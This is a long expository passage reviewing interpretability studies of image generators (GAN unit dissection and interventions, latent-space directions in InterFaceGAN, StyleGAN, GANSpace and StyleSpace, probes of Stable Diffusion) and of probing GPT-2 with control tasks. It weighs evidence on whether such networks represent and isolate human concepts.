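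The cut-offs for counting a match were much lower than 0.34. In 2018, a unit counted if its IoU was above 0.05 and its marks agreed with the segmenter on more than 75% of pixels. The poor match in the table passes both tests, but a unit unrelated to an object of that size could pass too, because two sets of 8 squares scattered at random over 64 would also overlap in one square on average. Chance can't explain most of the matches, however. Under the same cut-offs, the first layer of a living-room GAN had almost no units that matched objects, while layers 4 to 7 had many. In a bedroom GAN, the number of matches also grew during training.

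The 2020 study's cut-off of 0.04 is lower still, but it is stricter for large objects because the researchers marked only the top 1% of each unit's activations. Suppose trees fill an eighth of all pixels. Even if every marked pixel falls on a tree, the IoU is 0.01/0.125 = 0.08. To exceed 0.04, a unit needs just over half of its marked pixels on trees, about four times the chance rate. No unit can pass for an object that fills more than a quarter of all pixels. Scores from the two studies are therefore on different scales.

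To check the labels without relying on the segmenter, the team showed crowd workers in 2018 the regions where each of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room GAN activated most strongly, and asked them to describe the regions in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the answers were the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". The automatic procedure gave a confident label to 154 of those 201 units, and 104 of these labels matched the workers' word. Most of the others were close in meaning, such as "ottoman" where workers said "sofa". In a second survey, most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels as accurate. The automatic labels are therefore mostly sound for units that people describe consistently, but workers didn't agree on a word for the other 311 units, about 60% of the layer.

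### Switching units on and off

A unit can match trees without doing anything to produce them. To test for an effect, Bau and colleagues ran the generator twice from the same latent vector, once with a set of units forced to zero and once with the units forced to a high value, typically their mean activation where the object appears. The average causal effect is

ACE = E[*s*(*x*on)] − E[*s*(*x*off)]

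where *x*on and *x*off are the two pictures and *s* is the share of the picture that the segmenter assigns to the object. The researchers divided the result by the object's usual share so that they could compare rare objects with common ones. This follows the standard definition, which Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, give as the average outcome when an experimenter sets the cause to 1, minus the average when the experimenter sets it to 0.

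One drawback of the measure is that it combines the effects of inserting and removing objects. Suppose trees normally fill 10% of a picture. If forcing some units on raises this to 30% and forcing them off leaves it at 10%, the difference is 20 points, even though the existing trees don't need those units. The separate results for removal and insertion are more informative.

Objects usually depended on several units, so the researchers switched units in sets. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to try, so in 2018 they gave every unit a weight between 0 and 1. They started from the IoU scores, adjusted the weights step by step to raise the causal effect, and kept the 20 units with the largest weights. In 2020, they took the units with the highest IoU. They chose 20 in the first study to make comparisons between different objects and networks fair, so the number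 doesn't measure how many units an object needs.

In the church GAN, setting the 20 best-matching tree units to zero removed 53.3% of the tree pixels, averaged over 10,000 pictures. The trees became fewer and smaller, and Bau and colleagues describe other objects, such as buildings, as unchanged. Where a tree had stood in front of a building, the new picture showed walls and windows. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator had already computed the hidden part of the building. The eleven layers after layer 4 might instead fill any gap with whatever suits its surroundings, and the pictures alone don't rule this out.

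Similar sets of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains and windows from generated conference rooms.

The team also forced 20 door units on at one location in the grid. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size, material and orientation suited the wall. Spots with a window worked especially well. In the sky or on a tree, the same change almost never produced a door. The team traced the change through the network and found that it grew larger until layer 12, and grew more near buildings than near trees or sky, but they could not explain how the later layers suppressed it.

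This result makes the GAN's door look like a human concept in one respect, because the generator's behaviour reflects the fact that doors belong on buildings. In another respect the two look different, because a person can easily imagine a door in the sky, but an engineer couldn't use these units to generate a picture of it.

The best-controlled intervention switched off units associated with visible flaws in the pictures. A person looked at the ten pictures that activated each unit most strongly and, in about ten minutes, found 20 such units in layer 4. The team generated 10,000 pictures with high activations on those units and compared them with 50,000 photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two collections of pictures differ in the features that an image classifier computes from them. A lower FID is better. Switching off the 20 units cut the FID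 from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when random units were switched off.

*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, reports different figures, 52.87 and 32.11, with the same pattern. Both pairs of figures describe pictures the team selected because the faulty units were active, so they overstate the gain for the GAN's ordinary output. Still, the random control shows that a small set of units can have an effect that other sets of the same size lack. This result is weaker evidence about concepts, since nobody would claim that the GAN has a concept of a flaw.

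### Objects spread over many units

Wentworth described the embedding of "tree" as a neuron, a channel or a direction among a few neurons. The GAN results fit that description poorly. In the dining-room GAN, 31 of the 512 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables. In the living-room GAN, 65 matched sofas. Removing the 20 best tree units from the church GAN left nearly half of the tree pixels.

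Bau and colleagues tested how well a single window unit in the kitchen GAN predicts large windows. They generated 800 pictures with large windows and 800 without, and classified them by whether the unit's peak activation exceeded a fixed value. This was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The generator often drew large windows without activating the unit, so they concluded that other units could probably produce windows too.

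None of this rules out isolation, because a set of units also counts as a component. Trees might need fifty units that do nothing else, but the published figures don't establish that. A unit labelled "sofa" matches sofas better than it matches anything else on the list, but it may also contribute to carpets. Noting that the buildings look the same falls far short of Harding's control for such side effects, which would require measuring every other property before and after the intervention.

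Switching off 20 table units or 20 chair units in the conference-room GAN made the furniture smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated it, and the 2019 account concludes that "not every object has a simple causal encoding." Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as the chairs. In some scenes, a painting or another similar-looking object replaced the window. This might mean that the 20 window units encode only some of a window's features, and that other units produce a framed rectangle on the wall.

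Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is easy to remove if the GAN has learned that it is optional. Practically every conference room has chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms, so the generator never had to produce these rooms without them. If they are right, how well a GAN isolates a concept depends on which combinations appear in its training photographs. Similarly, the theorem of Kong and colleagues does not separate knights from horses if the two always appear together. Another explanation is that furniture in conference rooms depends on more than 20 units. Switching off larger sets of units and checking whether the last chairs disappear before the rest of the room degrades would help decide between these explanations.

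### The limits of the label set

The automatic procedure can label a unit only with a concept on the segmenter's list. It had no confident label for 47 of the 201 units that crowd workers named consistently. One of these units marked the white letterbox bars along the top and bottom of some pictures. The segmenter had no class for the bars, though they were evidently common enough in the training photographs for the GAN to learn a unit for them. If some of the 311 units without an agreed name follow properties that nobody has a word for, neither the segmenter nor the crowd workers could have identified them.

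The pictures that activate a unit most strongly can also mislead, as with the hypothetical unit that fires on summer trees. People who judged one unit by its top 20 pictures called it "sofa". Over 1,000 pictures, it was active mostly on ceilings, and the automatic procedure labelled it as a ceiling unit.

Another weakness is that the same segmenter selects the units and scores the interventions. If it mistook dark hedges for trees, units that draw hedges would get the label "tree". Switching them off would then reduce the number of "tree" pixels, so the intervention would appear to confirm the wrong label. The segmenter did make mistakes on distorted pictures from an older GAN trained on bedrooms, finding sky, ground and buildings in them. The team dealt with this by ignoring the units associated with the least realistic pictures. But forcing units to unusual values can make any generator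 produce strange pictures, so the segmenter may also mislabel the results of interventions.

The crowd workers' answers guard against this problem in the labels, and the removal of trees is visible in the published examples, but the 53.3% figure comes from the segmenter alone. The 2020 study used a better test on a different kind of network, a scene classifier. Bau and colleagues took a unit that matched aeroplanes and tested it on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs labelled by people, where it distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. Generated pictures have no labels, so a comparable test of a generator would require people to label the pictures before and after each intervention.

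The sequel repeats the main findings with a different threshold and more classes, but it comes from largely the same team. Surveys have mostly restated the method. Moraffah and colleagues summarised it in 2020, and *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes the same two steps without testing them again.

### Hobson's "green thing" objection

Hobson suspected that the tree unit might represent green things. A high IoU with trees would not rule this out. If trees filled 20% of the pixels in the church pictures, grass filled 10%, and nothing else were green, a unit that marked exactly the green pixels would have an IoU of 0.67 with "tree" and 0.33 with "grass". It would receive the label "tree", with a score almost twice that of the table unit. In 2018, the list of concepts contained no colours, so no better label was available.

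In 2020, the list of labels included 11 colours, and six units in one layer of the kitchen GAN matched a colour better than they matched any object or part. The procedure can therefore identify a colour unit when that colour is on the list. But for the trees in the church GAN, the team ranked the units by their IoU with "tree" and didn't compare this with their IoU with "green".

Other results count more heavily against Hobson. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show that one unit of the church GAN draws trees and another draws grass, which would be odd if both just stood for green. The interventions are stronger evidence. If the 20 tree units controlled only colour, switching them off should leave brown or grey trees. Instead, the trees shrank or vanished and walls appeared in their place. Forcing the units on at new locations produced trees in forms that fitted the surroundings.

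None of this rules out a weaker version of the objection, that the units might represent some greenness as well as trees. That would explain the brownish grass that Hobson noticed. The researchers' remark that buildings stayed the same isn't evidence against this, because the buildings weren't green to begin with. Measuring the area and colour of the grass before and after the intervention would be easy and would settle the matter. Checking whether the units are active for bare winter trees would also help, since those trees aren't green.

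Hobson also asked about a single unit, but the evidence against him comes mostly from sets of 20 units, so it doesn't settle what any one of those units represents.

### Swapping groups of channels

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) argue in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* that single neurons may be the wrong level to study, because the activity of many neurons can be closely linked. They look instead for modules, which are groups of channels that an experimenter can change independently of the rest of the layer.

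They define a module as a group of channels for which every setting the group reaches in ordinary use can occur together with every setting the remaining channels reach. For example, if the group has only the settings *a* and *b*, and the remaining channels only *c* and *d*, the group is a module if all four pairs can occur. If only (*a*, *c*) and (*b*, *d*) occur, it isn't a module, and forcing the pair (*a*, *d*) puts the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. Changing a module within its usual range therefore always gives a picture that the generator could also have produced unaided.

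To test whether a group of units is a module, the researchers generate two pictures from different latent vectors, then generate the first again with the group's activations copied from the second. If the group is a module for hair, the result should be the first face with the second person's hair. Copied activations stay within the group's normal range, which is an advantage over setting units to zero or to a constant. The procedure also doesn't require a segmenter or a list of concepts.

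To find candidate groups of channels, Besserve and colleagues swapped one channel at a time between random pairs of pictures and recorded how much each pixel changed on average. They then grouped the channels that had similar maps. For a variational autoencoder on celebrity portraits, this gave three groups, which affected the background, the face and the hair. When the researchers repeated the grouping on overlapping parts of the data, more than 90% of the channels that the two runs shared landed in the same group. With four groups, consistency dropped considerably.

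In a simple GAN called DCGAN, three groups again seemed best, but one combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head, another covered the rest of the face, and the third covered the sides of the picture, including hair and background. Besserve and colleagues concede that these groups are "less aligned with high level concepts", although the pictures made by swapping them still looked good. It could therefore be possible to isolate a group that doesn't match a human concept.

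BEGAN, a larger face generator, had three groups of channels. One corresponded to hair, another to the mouth, nose and outline of the eyes, and the third to the eyelids and the shape of the face. In this model, the researchers had to swap channels in two successive layers to get a noticeable effect. The swaps did little damage to the pictures. With the FID between ordinary BEGAN output and real photographs set to 1, the FID between the swapped pictures and the photographs was 1.02 to 1.16, and the FID between the swapped pictures and the ordinary output was at most 0.10.

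The study also tested BigGAN, which generates images of a thousand kinds of object. Swapping channels between a cock and an ostrich could change the background and leave a very similar bird in front. One swap between a koala and a teddy bear produced a teddy bear in a tree, and another produced an animal with the texture of a teddy bear and the colour of a koala. The second result suggests that the swapped channels carried only some of the animal's properties. BigGAN also receives the object's label as an input, so it can't show what a network learns without labels.

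One weakness of the grouping is that it compares channels by where in the picture they have an effect. In portraits with the same framing, location is a good guide to meaning because the eyes are always in about the same spot. Besserve and colleagues prove that a related procedure finds the true modules in a simplified network, provided each module has some area of the picture that only it affects. In church pictures, trees and towers can appear in many of the same places, so their maps of change could look much the same. The method also assigns each channel to only one group, so it would miss a concept that lies along a direction across channels from several groups.

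## Directions in the latent space of image generators

A concept that is spread over many channels may still have a single direction in the latent vector, from which the generator computes the whole picture. Suppose *z* is the latent vector of a generated face and *n* is a direction of length 1. To edit the face, one computes

*z*′ = *z* + *αn*

and runs the generator again, where *α* sets how far to move. If *n* is a good direction for age, a positive *α* makes the face older, a negative *α* makes it younger, and nothing else about the person changes. Every visible attribute is decodable from the latent vector, as it is from each layer, but it is much less obvious that moving along a straight line can change one attribute alone.

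### Directions from labelled faces

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, used a method they call InterFaceGAN to look for directions for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. They generated 500,000 faces with a Progressive GAN, the kind of generator that Bau and colleagues dissected, and scored each face for these attributes with a classifier trained on labelled photographs. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and used 70% of them to fit a plane that separates the latent vectors of the two groups. The direction *n* is the plane's normal, the vector perpendicular to it.

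They then checked how many faces fell on the correct side of each plane, first among the remaining 6,000 clear-cut faces and then among the other 480,000:

| Attribute | Clear-cut faces | All other faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pose (left or right) | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

Some of the drop in the last column probably comes from ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones, on which the classifier is unreliable. The 80.1% for glasses is less impressive than it looks, because this GAN rarely generates them. If fewer than a fifth of the faces had glasses, always predicting "no glasses" would be more accurate.

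Moving along the normals changed all five attributes as intended, but faces moved more than five units from a plane no longer looked like the same person. The entries of *z* are drawn independently from a standard bell curve, so fewer than one latent vector in a million lies that far from a given plane.

The labels determine which concepts this method tests for. Shen and colleagues also marked 4,000 flawed pictures by hand, fitted a plane to them and found a "quality" direction that repaired some of the flaws. The method can therefore show that a GAN has a usable direction for age, but not that age is one of the variables the GAN itself uses to represent faces.

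### Age and glasses

Adding glasses to a face in this GAN also tends to make it older and more male. The directions for age and glasses have a cosine of 0.38, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

The training photographs explain much of this. Suppose a face's age score is proportional to *a*·*z* and its glasses score to *g*·*z*. Because the entries of *z* are independent and have variance 1, the correlation between the two scores over many generated faces is

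corr(*a*·*z*, *g*·*z*) = *a*·*g*

which is the cosine. In the photographs, older people wear glasses more often. A GAN that reproduces this correlation can't have the two directions at right angles, provided the scores really are linear in *z*. The measurements fit well: the correlation over the generated faces was 0.35, close to the cosine of 0.38. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, a longer version of the study, also found that the correlations in the generated faces were very close to those in the training photographs.

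To change age without glasses, Shen and colleagues subtract from *a* the part that points along *g*, which leaves *a* − 0.38*g*. The formula predicts these effects for *α* = 2:

| Direction | Change in *a*·*z* (age) | Change in *g*·*z* (glasses) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| *g* | 0.76 | 2.00 |
| *a* − 0.38*g* | 1.71 | 0 |

The projection reduces the change in age by about a seventh and removes the predicted change in glasses. In the published examples, adding glasses no longer ages the face once the age and gender directions have been projected out.

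The formula is only an approximation. It predicts equal side effects in both directions, but in the 2020 measurements, moving towards glasses raised the age score a lot, while moving towards old age hardly affected the glasses score. This may be because a face either has glasses or doesn't, so a small push towards them may leave most faces without any.

A more basic limitation is that researchers can only project out concepts they have already identified and labelled. The direction *g* comes from a classifier that people trained to recognise glasses. In one example, Shen and colleagues changed gender while holding glasses and age fixed, and the hair blended into the background. They suggest training a background predictor and projecting out its direction too, so each newly noticed side effect requires another label.

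The person editing an image also has to decide which correlated changes belong to the concept and which are side effects, because the correlations don't distinguish them. Wrinkles and glasses both become more common with age, but people treat only wrinkles as part of looking old. Projecting out wrinkles would remove much of what "older" means in a picture.

### StyleGAN's intermediate space

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, a generator in which attributes should be easier to separate. A small mapping network first turns *z* into another list of 512 numbers, *w*. Each layer of the generator then uses *w* to set the strength of its channels.

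*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* explains the advantage of the intermediate vector *w* over the input vector *z* with a training set that contains no long-haired men. Suppose masculinity and hair length each had their own straight direction in *z*. Because *z* is drawn from a bell curve that covers every combination of the two, the generator would sometimes draw a long-haired man, and the discriminator would score the picture low. Training therefore has to bend the map from *z* to pictures until no *z* produces that combination. The distribution of *w* is not prescribed, so the mapping network, which computes *w* from *z*, can leave the region for long-haired men empty and keep both directions straight.

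This shows only that *w* could separate the attributes. Karras and colleagues expect training to separate them because generating realistic pictures should be easier from separate factors. That is the kind of inductive bias that Locatello and colleagues' theorem allows.

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* tests whether attributes are easier to separate in *w*, the intermediate latent space of StyleGAN, than in *z*, the input space of a traditional generator. Using generators trained on 70,000 portraits, it fits a separating plane for each of 40 attributes. It then measures the uncertainty *H* that remains about each attribute once a point's side of the plane is known, and combines the results as exp(Σ*H*), for which 1 is perfect. The score was 10.78 for *z* and 3.79 for *w*. Pictures also changed more smoothly along paths through *w*. The average "perceptual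 path length", which is large when a small step changes the picture abruptly, was 412 for *z* and 234 for *w*.

When Karras and colleagues put a mapping network in front of the traditional generator, its FID improved from 5.25 to 4.87, but the separability score of *z* worsened from 10.78 to 170.29. The mapping network's output, *w*, scored 6.52. The pictures therefore improved while *z* became far more entangled. Path lengths also rose slowly late in training as the FID continued to improve, which the researchers read as a sign of increasing entanglement. This is some evidence against the view that concepts separate because separation helps a generator imitate its data, although path length measures separation only indirectly.

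Even in *w*, age and glasses were not completely separate. Shen and colleagues found that nearly all their directions in *w* were at right angles, but moving a face along the age direction could still add glasses. Projection didn't help because there was almost nothing to subtract. They conclude that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that already includes glasses. Right angles in *w* don't guarantee that two attributes vary separately, because the equality between cosine and correlation depends on the bell-curve distribution of *z*, which *w* doesn't share.

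### Principal components

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, looked for directions without using labels. They drew a million latent vectors for StyleGAN2, a revised version of StyleGAN, computed *w* for each, and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the values of *w* spread most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to it, and so on. It would be useless in *z*, which spreads equally in all directions. A person then moves some pictures along each component, sees what changes and names the component. In StyleGAN, the person can also apply an edit to only some of the layers.

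For faces, the largest component controlled gender fairly cleanly. The next one mixed gender with head rotation, but applying it only to the first three layers gave a much purer rotation. In every model examined, large changes in viewpoint and layout were confined to roughly the first 20 components.

The team compared principal components with random directions in a generator of cat images. When they fixed the first eight principal components and randomised the other 504, the pose and camera angle stayed about the same while the cat and background changed. Randomising only the first eight had the opposite effect. Eight random directions produced no such separation. The comparison favours principal components, since the first eight capture far more of the total variation than eight random directions do. But that doesn't by itself explain why pose and appearance separate.

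Many components still combined changes that people would consider separate. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Other edits failed on certain faces. The "wrinkles" edit aged adults but had no significant effect on a child, and lipstick hardly showed on men. These edits work only in combinations similar to those in the training photographs, as with the doors that Bau and colleagues could not place in the sky.

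The names given to directions can also be misleading. BigGAN had a direction that made pictures bluer, which might mean winter for some kinds of object and night-time for others. Someone who had looked at only one kind of object could easily have called the direction "winter".

Härkönen and colleagues compared their edits with InterFaceGAN's only by eye and found theirs slightly more entangled. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (2023), Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan confirmed that edits made with Härkönen's method can be highly entangled. They got less entangled edits from independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are as independent as possible rather than directions with the greatest spread. This fits the identifiability result for linear mixtures of non-Gaussian signals, since Härkönen and colleagues had found that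 values along StyleGAN2's components were nearly independent and not quite Gaussian.

### One number per channel

Each layer of StyleGAN2 also converts *w* into one scale factor per channel. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, treat these factors as a space of their own. The face generator has 9,088 of them, of which 6,048 control the channels that build up the picture and the rest control its conversion to colours. Because each factor acts on its own channel, attributes are more likely to correspond to a single factor than to a single coordinate of *z*.

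Wu and colleagues labelled generated faces with classifiers for 31 attributes and computed three scores, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement is high if each number in the latent code captures at most one attribute. Completeness is high if one number is enough to capture each attribute. Informativeness measures how accurately the attributes can be predicted from the latent code.

| | *z* | *w* | Scale factors |
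|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Completeness | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Informativeness | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The attributes can be decoded about equally well from *w* and from the scale factors, but they correspond to single numbers much more closely in the scale factors. Like several of the measures in Locatello's study, the first two scores are lower when an attribute is stored cleanly along a direction that combines several numbers, so they may understate how separable the attributes are in *w*.

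To find channels that affect one region, the team calculated which pixels would respond to a small change in each channel and compared them with a segmenter's map of the face. Of the 6,048 channels, 1,871 (31%) consistently affected one kind of region, most often clothes or hair. The shares were lower for cars (15%) and bedrooms (8%). Some of the controls were very fine, with separate channels for whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring.

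Next, they took 1,000 faces with a given attribute, ranked the channels by how consistently their factors differed from the average, and inspected the top 30 by hand. For 16 of 26 attributes, including gender, smiling and grey hair, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute on its own. This was much closer to Wentworth's picture of a single channel per concept than the sets of 20 units in the church GAN were.

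The generator's channels don't always match human categories. The top channel for black hair was also the top channel for blond hair, so it seems to represent a scale from dark to light that people divide into categories. "Young" had no channel of its own, but wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each did. The generator can vary these signs of age separately, but changing age as a whole requires a combination of channels. The individual channels don't show that wrinkles are part of age and glasses are an accessory.

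Wu and colleagues also measured side effects, which brings their test closer to the control Harding demands. They changed a face until the classifier's score for the target attribute had moved by a set amount, then averaged the changes in the scores for all other attributes. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, changing a single channel caused smaller side effects than using InterFaceGAN or GANSpace at every strength they tested.

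The classifiers that measure these side effects also entangle concepts. A lipstick classifier may miss lipstick on a man who is clearly wearing it, because few men wore lipstick in its training photographs. Wu and colleagues therefore rely on changes in the classifiers' scores instead of their yes-or-no outputs. That helps, but if a lipstick score partly tracks gender, an edit that changes only gender will still appear to change the lipstick. The test also can't detect changes in attributes that have no classifier.

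### Depth and surfaces

*StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (2023) examines properties of a scene that are only implicit in photographs. Adding a suitable offset to StyleGAN's latent variables turns a generated image of a bedroom into a map of its depth. Other offsets produce maps of surface normals (the direction each surface faces), albedo (a surface's own colour, without the lighting) or shading. StyleGAN had seen no such maps in training. Its maps compare well with those of specialised networks and hold up better when the lighting changes.

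The study shows that some image transformations can't be obtained with an offset. This makes the maps good evidence that depth can be decoded by simple means, since an offset that could produce any picture would prove little. The maps don't show that depth can be isolated, because the offset replaces the whole photograph instead of moving one object further away and leaving the others alone.

### Diffusion models

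*StyleFusion* (2021) described StyleGAN as widely regarded as the state of the art. Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs in image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, using a network trained to predict the noise in corrupted images. Most well-known diffusion models also take a written prompt.

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested whether one of these models, Stable Diffusion 1.4, represents depth and the division between the main object and the background. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept 617 after removing offensive and corrupted pictures and those without usable depth or a clear object. Two existing networks labeled each picture with an outline of the main object and a depth map. The team trained linear probes to predict these labels from the model's activations,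 using 246 pictures for training and 371 for testing.

They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match. For depth, they used the root-mean-square error (RMSE), where lower is better.

| Source of the activations | Dice, main object | RMSE, depth |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
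| Stable Diffusion, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Same network with random weights, step 15 (best result) | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Decoder that turns the result into pixels, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |

The comparison with the random network shows that the probes' success depended partly on what the trained network had learned. The results from the early steps are more striking. At step 2, the probes could already outline the main object, even though the picture still looked like noise to a person and the network that had supplied the outlines couldn't find the object in it.

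To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically in a picture 512 pixels wide. They kept the prompt and initial noise the same, and during the first five steps they adjusted the activations until the probe's prediction matched the shifted outline. They did this five times for each test picture. The median Dice coefficient between the shifted outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. A similar shift of the whole depth map gave a median error of 0.63, compared with 1.02 without the intervention.

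The activations that the probes read therefore influence where things appear. But the team compared their interventions only with no intervention, not with changes of the same size in random directions. They also scored only the property they had set out to change. The published examples show a recognisable object in a new place, but the scores don't measure how much else changed.

Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) try to make such control practical in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*. They insert a small network into a trained GAN or diffusion model, whose own weights stay fixed. This network converts the model's activations into scores for a list of concepts, such as "smiling", plus 40 numbers for everything else, and then rebuilds the activations. A user edits a picture by changing one concept's score before the network rebuilds the activations.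 The training penalises unwanted changes in the other listed concepts.

In Kulkarni and colleagues' main comparison on celebrity portraits, the inserted network predicted the concepts with 86.6% accuracy, but only 47.3% of the edits succeeded. A simpler version only predicts the concepts, then searches for a small change to the activations that gives the desired prediction. It reached 87.7% accuracy, and 51.1% of its edits succeeded, compared with 25.6% for an earlier method that trains the whole generator from scratch. They report average gains over earlier work of 31% for GANs and 28% for diffusion models, so the technique seems to work about equally well on both.

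The gap between accuracy and success again shows that a concept is easier to read from the activations than to change. The study also reveals less about what the generators separate without supervision than the work of Kong and colleagues, who use a sparse autoencoder to find the components. Kulkarni and colleagues choose the concepts in advance and take the labels from a classifier or from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. The inserted encoder has four layers and is trained specifically to separate those concepts, so it could succeed even if the diffusion model had no simple component for any of them.

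## Probes and written descriptions of neurons in GPT-2

Bau and colleagues could compare a GAN's units with the outlines of trees in a picture. For GPT-2, the nearest equivalent is a collection of sentences in which linguists have marked the parts of speech, phrases and names. *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) distinguishes two ways of matching activations to concepts. Probing starts from a concept and tests whether a classifier can find it in the activations, so it misses any concept that nobody thought to look for. Labelling starts from a neuron or direction and looks for the concept it corresponds to, so it misses concepts along directions nobody examined.

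### How probing works

To probe GPT-2 for parts of speech, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run labelled sentences through GPT-2 and save the activations at each word, for example the 768 numbers in one layer of GPT-2 Small's residual stream.
2. Pair each list of activations with the word's label, such as "noun".
3. Train a small classifier on most of these pairs, leaving GPT-2 itself unchanged.
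4. Count how often the classifier gives the right label on sentences it has not seen.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe has at least one hidden layer between the activations and the label scores, so it can also learn rules such as "exactly one of these two units is on".

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, probed GPT-2 Small for five properties, using about 116,000 training examples from OntoNotes, a collection of annotated texts. They also ran the probes on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

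| Property | Linear probe | MLP probe | MLP probe, random GPT-2 | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89.6 | 94.0 | 47.9 | 12.6 |
| Type of phrase | 71.3 | 82.1 | 45.2 | 35.7 |
| Type of name (person, date and so on) | 87.8 | 88.4 | 35.9 | 15.9 |
| Role in an event (who did what to whom) | 77.4 | 84.1 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| Whether two expressions mean the same thing or person | 81.2 | 87.1 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

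All five properties are decodable, and training made them much easier to decode. The gap between the two probes is hard to interpret because the linear probe used only the last layer, while the MLP probe used a mixture of all twelve.

A probe's accuracy can overstate what a network has learned. The random network has learned nothing about nouns, but a probe on its activations still correctly identifies the part of speech almost half the time. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, so the probe can learn during its own training that "door" is a noun.

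### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can learn in this way. They give every distinct word a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is

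selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Here is an invented example:

| Word | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| They | pronoun | noun |
| walk | verb | preposition |
| before | preposition | adjective |
| the | determiner | verb |
| long | adjective | noun |
| walk | noun | preposition |

Suppose one probe has memorised a single label for each word, with "noun" for "walk". It gets five of the six real labels right (83%) and all six control labels, so its selectivity is −17 points. Another probe recognises grammar perfectly but can't tell one noun from another. It gets all the real labels right but has to guess the control labels. If it gets one in six of those right (17%), its selectivity is 83 points.

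Hewitt and Liang tested only ELMo, a 2018 language model whose architecture differs from GPT-2's. On its first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random control labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on the control labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech.

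Selectivity can also change conclusions about where a model represents something. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes individual words easier to identify, not because it represents grammar better.

On GPT-2, Li and colleagues found a selectivity of 40.8 for the linear probe and 24.4 for the MLP probe. Their experiment also exposed a flaw in the measure. The MLP probe's control accuracy was 69.6% on the trained GPT-2 but only 45.7% on the random one, whereas it should be the same on any network if it depended only on the probe's capacity. The control task therefore partly measures how clearly the network represents which word it is processing, and a network that does this well gets a lower selectivity.

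The flaw matters most for the prompting method that Li and colleagues propose. They train a short list of vectors and place it before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label, without an added classifier. On the random GPT-2, this method got 13.1% of the parts of speech right, hardly better than always choosing the most common one. By that baseline, the method learns almost nothing on its own. But on the trained GPT-2, it got 94.3% of the real labels and 74.5% of the control labels right, the lowest selectivity of the three methods. According to the MLP probe, GPT-2 encodes parts of speech in earlier layers than the other four properties, while the prompting method places them in later layers.

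*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control tasks. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation and the task is nothing like language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A complicated probe requires extra bits, so no separate control is necessary.

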